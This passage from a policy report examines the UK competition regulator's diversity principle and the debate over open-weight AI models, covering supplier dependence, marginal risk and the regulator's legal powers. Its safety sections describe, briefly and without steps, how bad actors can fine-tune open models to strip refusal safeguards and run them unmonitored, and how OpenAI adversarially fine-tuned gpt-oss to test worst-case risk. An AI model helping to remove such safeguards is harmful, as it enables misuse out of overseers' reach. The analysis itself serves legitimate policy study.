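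A long delay would matter greatly to customers who need recent models. Suppose Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind the leading closed models at release. Just before the next release, Moonshot's customers are using a model that is ten months behind. If Moonshot releases only once a year, that gap grows to sixteen months, even if each new model still starts four months behind. Customers could switch to DeepSeek or Z.ai in the meantime, but a chip shortage would probably slow those developers too.

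### One dependence or another

Chinese suppliers make deployers less dependent on the large American firms. These suppliers compete with one another and decide for themselves what to publish, so Meta's retreat in April did not end the supply of strong open models. They also rely less on the six companies whose partnerships the CMA counted, although many still want Nvidia's chips.

The new dependence is partly political. Meta could close only its own models, but the Chinese government could restrict Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all at once. The US government can make it harder for all of them to train new models, and by July American policymakers were also discussing a ban on open models from particular countries. Having several Chinese developers to choose from is therefore good protection if one company changes its strategy, but much weaker protection against a change in government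 policy.

Businesses could keep using the Chinese weights they had already downloaded, where their country's laws allowed it. For newer open models, they would have to rely mainly on companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mistral. The first three are large American developers, and all four also sell closed models or have kept some of their best work closed.

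## The diversity principle and the debate over open weights

The CMA proposed its diversity principle in response to dependence on a few suppliers. In its September 2023 press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the CMA worded the principle as "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed". It changed this in April 2024 to "sustained diversity of business models and model types", according to *UK competition regulator updates on AI foundation models*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

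The later version covers more kinds of variety, such as size and specialisation, but no longer names open models. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained that it wanted the principle to cover the widest possible range, as well as the "crucial role" that open-source models could play in competition, so the omission does not mean that it had lost interest in open models.

The 2024 wording is easier to satisfy than the 2023 version. Suppose five developers sell large, small and specialised models through APIs, on various payment plans, and nobody publishes any weights. They could argue that this meets the 2024 wording, although it would plainly have failed the 2023 one. The CMA partly addresses this in its accompanying text by saying that the market should also keep a variety of ways to release models. But it wrote that losing open-source models would concern it "if that resulted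 in less choice for consumers and businesses". It might therefore accept a market with only closed models if customers still had enough choice.

### Why the CMA wanted a mix

Under a separate principle, choice, customers should be able to decide how they use models and to switch between them. The CMA argued that this freedom means little unless the available models differ. The furniture shop might be free to leave OpenAI, but it would gain nothing if every other developer sold a similar model at a similar price. The CMA did not want businesses to have to "overfit", by which it meant paying for a model far more capable than they need. The shop wants a cheap model that can answer questions about deliveries, while a bank may want to keep its data on its own machines. Some businesses told the CMA that they mixed open and closed models.

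Besides models, open developers such as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face share data sets, research and advice with other developers. The CMA suggested that a business worried about copyright might choose an open model with well-documented training data, so developers might start to compete on accountability. Most leading open-weight models would not help such a business, because their developers keep the training data secret.

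The other reason for diversity was resilience. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) warned against over-dependence on a handful of firms in sectors such as finance, healthcare and defence. If most hospitals used one developer's model, a single outage or hidden fault could affect them all. An open model protects a hospital well against a supplier withdrawing its product, since the hospital keeps its copy, but less well against hidden faults. The 100,000 or more models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen may share weaknesses from Alibaba's original training, so the number of separately trained models matters more for resilience than the total number of models.

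None of this means that the CMA considers open models better. In March 2025 it published a joint position with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025) says that businesses sometimes wrongly believed the two regulators favoured certain ways of releasing models. The regulators "do not endorse or oppose a particular approach" as long as the developer obeys the law.

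### Cardell's own statements

Cardell has said very little in public about open models. She did not mention them in her comments on the proposed principles in 2023 or in her Washington speech in April 2024. *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (Cardell, 2024), published that November, summarises a talk she gave at a Financial Times conference. In it she praised both the largest firms and "scrappy start-ups", and warned that heavy-handed regulation could stunt growth, but again did not discuss open release. When a House of Lords committee wrote to her about language models in 2023, her colleague Will Hayter replied. Hayter (2023) told the committee that a few strong firms might come to offer models "on a closed-source basis only".

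Cardell's most relevant remarks answered a question in Washington about safety and security. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, she said that these subjects were outside the CMA's direct remit but had important connections with competition. She said that AI could automate the spread of harm when something went wrong, and suggested "plurality of models, with appropriate safeguards" as a way to reduce the danger. She welcomed new safety standards but noted that the largest technology companies were heavily involved in writing them, and said the standards should not act "as a blocker for innovators and challengers".

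Having many different models protects better against accidents than against crime. If two banks use different models to detect fraud, a flaw in one model will probably not disable both banks' systems. But a fraudster who wants help writing convincing emails needs only one model that provides it, and every additional model with weak safeguards makes one easier to find. Cardell's condition about safeguards is therefore essential to her argument, and it is harder to meet with open models than with closed ones.

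Her warning about safety standards is easier to apply to open models. A large company can afford expensive tests and may benefit if smaller rivals cannot. The CMA wrote in 2023 that overly burdensome regulation could concentrate the market. In 2024 it endorsed a Lords committee's recommendation that the government make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. These are good reasons to check how much a safety rule would cost small developers, but they do not show that any particular rule costs too much.

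### The safety case against releasing weights

In 2024, the CMA held that open and closed models both carry risks and that both need technical and policy measures to reduce them. It added that the rules should not place "a disproportionate burden" on open models.

The same rule can affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose a law required every developer to watch for misuse of its models. OpenAI could comply, because customers' requests pass through computers it controls. DeepSeek could not monitor copies of its models on other people's machines, so the law would effectively ban it from publishing weights. Whether that burden would be disproportionate depends on how much more dangerous open models are, and the CMA did not offer a way to decide.

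Data protection law already has a milder version of this effect. Almond and Hayter noted that a closed developer can use technical controls in its API to detect and prevent misuse of personal data. An open developer may have to rely on its licence and must then show that the terms work in practice.

The strongest objection to open weights is that nobody can undo a release. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and closed developers can also add filters and monitor what customers do. One developer told the CMA that people with bad intentions can more easily remove the safeguards from an open model. They can fine-tune it to stop refusing, then run it where nobody can monitor them. A closed developer that discovers a serious problem can change the model or shut off access, while an open developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

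The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, raised the same concerns. It recognised that open-weight models have large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources, but warned that developers cannot recall the models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

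### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release reply that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the additional harm a new model makes possible compared with closed models, older open models or a search engine. In August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding little added risk, but the experiment was a serious attempt to find out what an attacker might do.

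The answer depends heavily on which model the new one is compared with. If each new open model only has to be about as dangerous as the last one, a series of small steps can add up to a large increase. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out just eight months after gpt-oss and was much more capable. Comparisons with closed models can also mislead, because an open model that helps with an attack may add considerable risk even if it is less capable than a closed model that refuses.

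Open models take several months to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity. This gives defenders some time to find and repair weaknesses using closed models before attackers can run equally capable ones without supervision. The delay may be long enough for a large software company, but a small hospital or local council may take longer to install the repairs.

Some safeguards may also be harder to remove than critics assume. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological threats from the training data for several small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after training on 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method would probably work less well for preventing hacking, because much of the necessary knowledge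 is ordinary programming.

The evidence therefore supports releasing models like gpt-oss much better than it supports releasing every future model. A developer would need to repeat the tests for each substantially more capable model, because it cannot undo a release.

### Scrutiny and concentrated power

Open release lets people outside the developer look for faults in a model. One stakeholder told the CMA that users who understand a model better can report problems, which helps the developer improve the next version. University researchers can also run experiments without the developer's permission.

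Open weights also help regulators. Hayter told the Lords in 2023 that the CMA's existing powers did not allow it to make a business run specific prompts through its AI system and hand over the results. If the business uses an unmodified open-weight model, officials can download the same model and test it themselves. They would still need the company's help to examine any private fine-tuning and the software around the model.

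Open weights also limit how much control a few companies have over AI. If all the best models were closed, their developers could decide who used them, for what purposes and on what terms. Cardell said in Washington that she did not want a few firms to control both how the most powerful models are built and how the rest of the economy uses them. This concern is strongest for businesses that cannot easily switch models and for researchers whose work might embarrass a developer.

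Competition can improve safety, since customers have reason to leave a developer whose model makes mistakes. But customers have less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit other people. A furniture shop wants accurate answers about deliveries but may not care whether the same model would help a stranger commit fraud. The CMA accepted in 2023 that competition might lead to too little investment in safety, and that wider regulation might then be necessary.

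### Other authorities and the British government

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, considered open weights more directly than the CMA. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had asked for a report on their risks and benefits. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and act if the risks became serious. This approach is compatible with the CMA's position but more useful to a government that has to decide when to intervene.

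Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were more openly favourable that month, saying in a blog post that open-weight models could encourage innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice. The FTC had also warned about firms that start open and close later, so its staff were not assuming these benefits would last.

The heads of the European, British and American competition authorities then set out three shared principles in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024): fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different products to work together) and choice. They supported choice among "diverse products and business models" but did not mention open weights. They also promised to examine closely any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy or security. A closed developer that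 cites safety when it calls for limits on open rivals may deserve similar scrutiny, though the statement does not cover that case.

The British government acknowledged in February 2024 that open-source AI helps innovation, transparency and accountability, but said it had to balance these benefits against the risks. It later offered more practical support, announcing a fellowship in July 2025 that would bring engineers into government for a year from January 2026 to build open-source AI tools for public services. Meta provided $1 million for the scheme, but launched Muse Spark as a closed model about three months after the fellows were due to start.

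### The principle's legal force

A firm that ignores the diversity principle breaks no law. To force a change, the CMA has to use one of its legal powers, each with its own conditions.

| Power | What the CMA must establish | How it might help open models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | An anti-competitive agreement or abuse of a dominant position | End a contract that unlawfully stops a start-up from publishing weights |
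| Merger control | A deal that qualifies for review and threatens competition | Block or change a takeover of an open developer |
| Market investigation | A feature of a market that harms competition, even if nobody broke the law | Improve access to cloud computing |
| Digital markets regime | A firm with "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity | Stop the firm from treating rival models unfairly in that activity |

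The digital markets regime began on 1 January 2025. Cardell explained it to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee six days later (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The CMA investigates one firm's position in one activity, and if it designates the firm, it can set requirements aimed at particular harms. She contrasted this with "broad-brush, blanket rules" for a whole sector. The CMA therefore cannot use the regime to tell all AI developers to keep some of their models open.

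Meta's decision to close Muse Spark shows how little the diversity principle can do alone. The decision reduced the supply of new open models, as the CMA had feared. But Meta had not bought a rival, and it was trailing the leading developers. A company can normally stop giving a product away without breaking competition law.

### The CMA's work since April 2024

The CMA promised another update on foundation models for autumn 2024. By December 2025 the review's web page listed no such update, and its timetable still ended with the technical report of April 2024. The CMA said instead that it was including its monitoring of AI in its other work. This fits what Hayter had told the Lords, that the CMA forms teams for particular projects and moves the staff elsewhere afterwards. The first review had taken the equivalent of about ten full-time staff four months.

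The CMA's clearest later statement on open models is its March 2025 joint position with the ICO. The CMA reaffirmed there that it valued a mix of open and closed models, but the statement contained no new evidence about whether open models constrained closed ones.

The CMA's formal action on AI has concentrated on how people reach AI services and how businesses treat their customers. It designated Google for general search in October 2025, and its work in 2026 has included choice screens, which ask people to pick a search service, and the application of consumer law to AI. Neither measure gives a developer much reason to publish the weights of its next model. A choice screen might help an assistant built on an open model find users. Consumer law gives a customer misled about a refund the same rights whether the business uses an open or a closed model.
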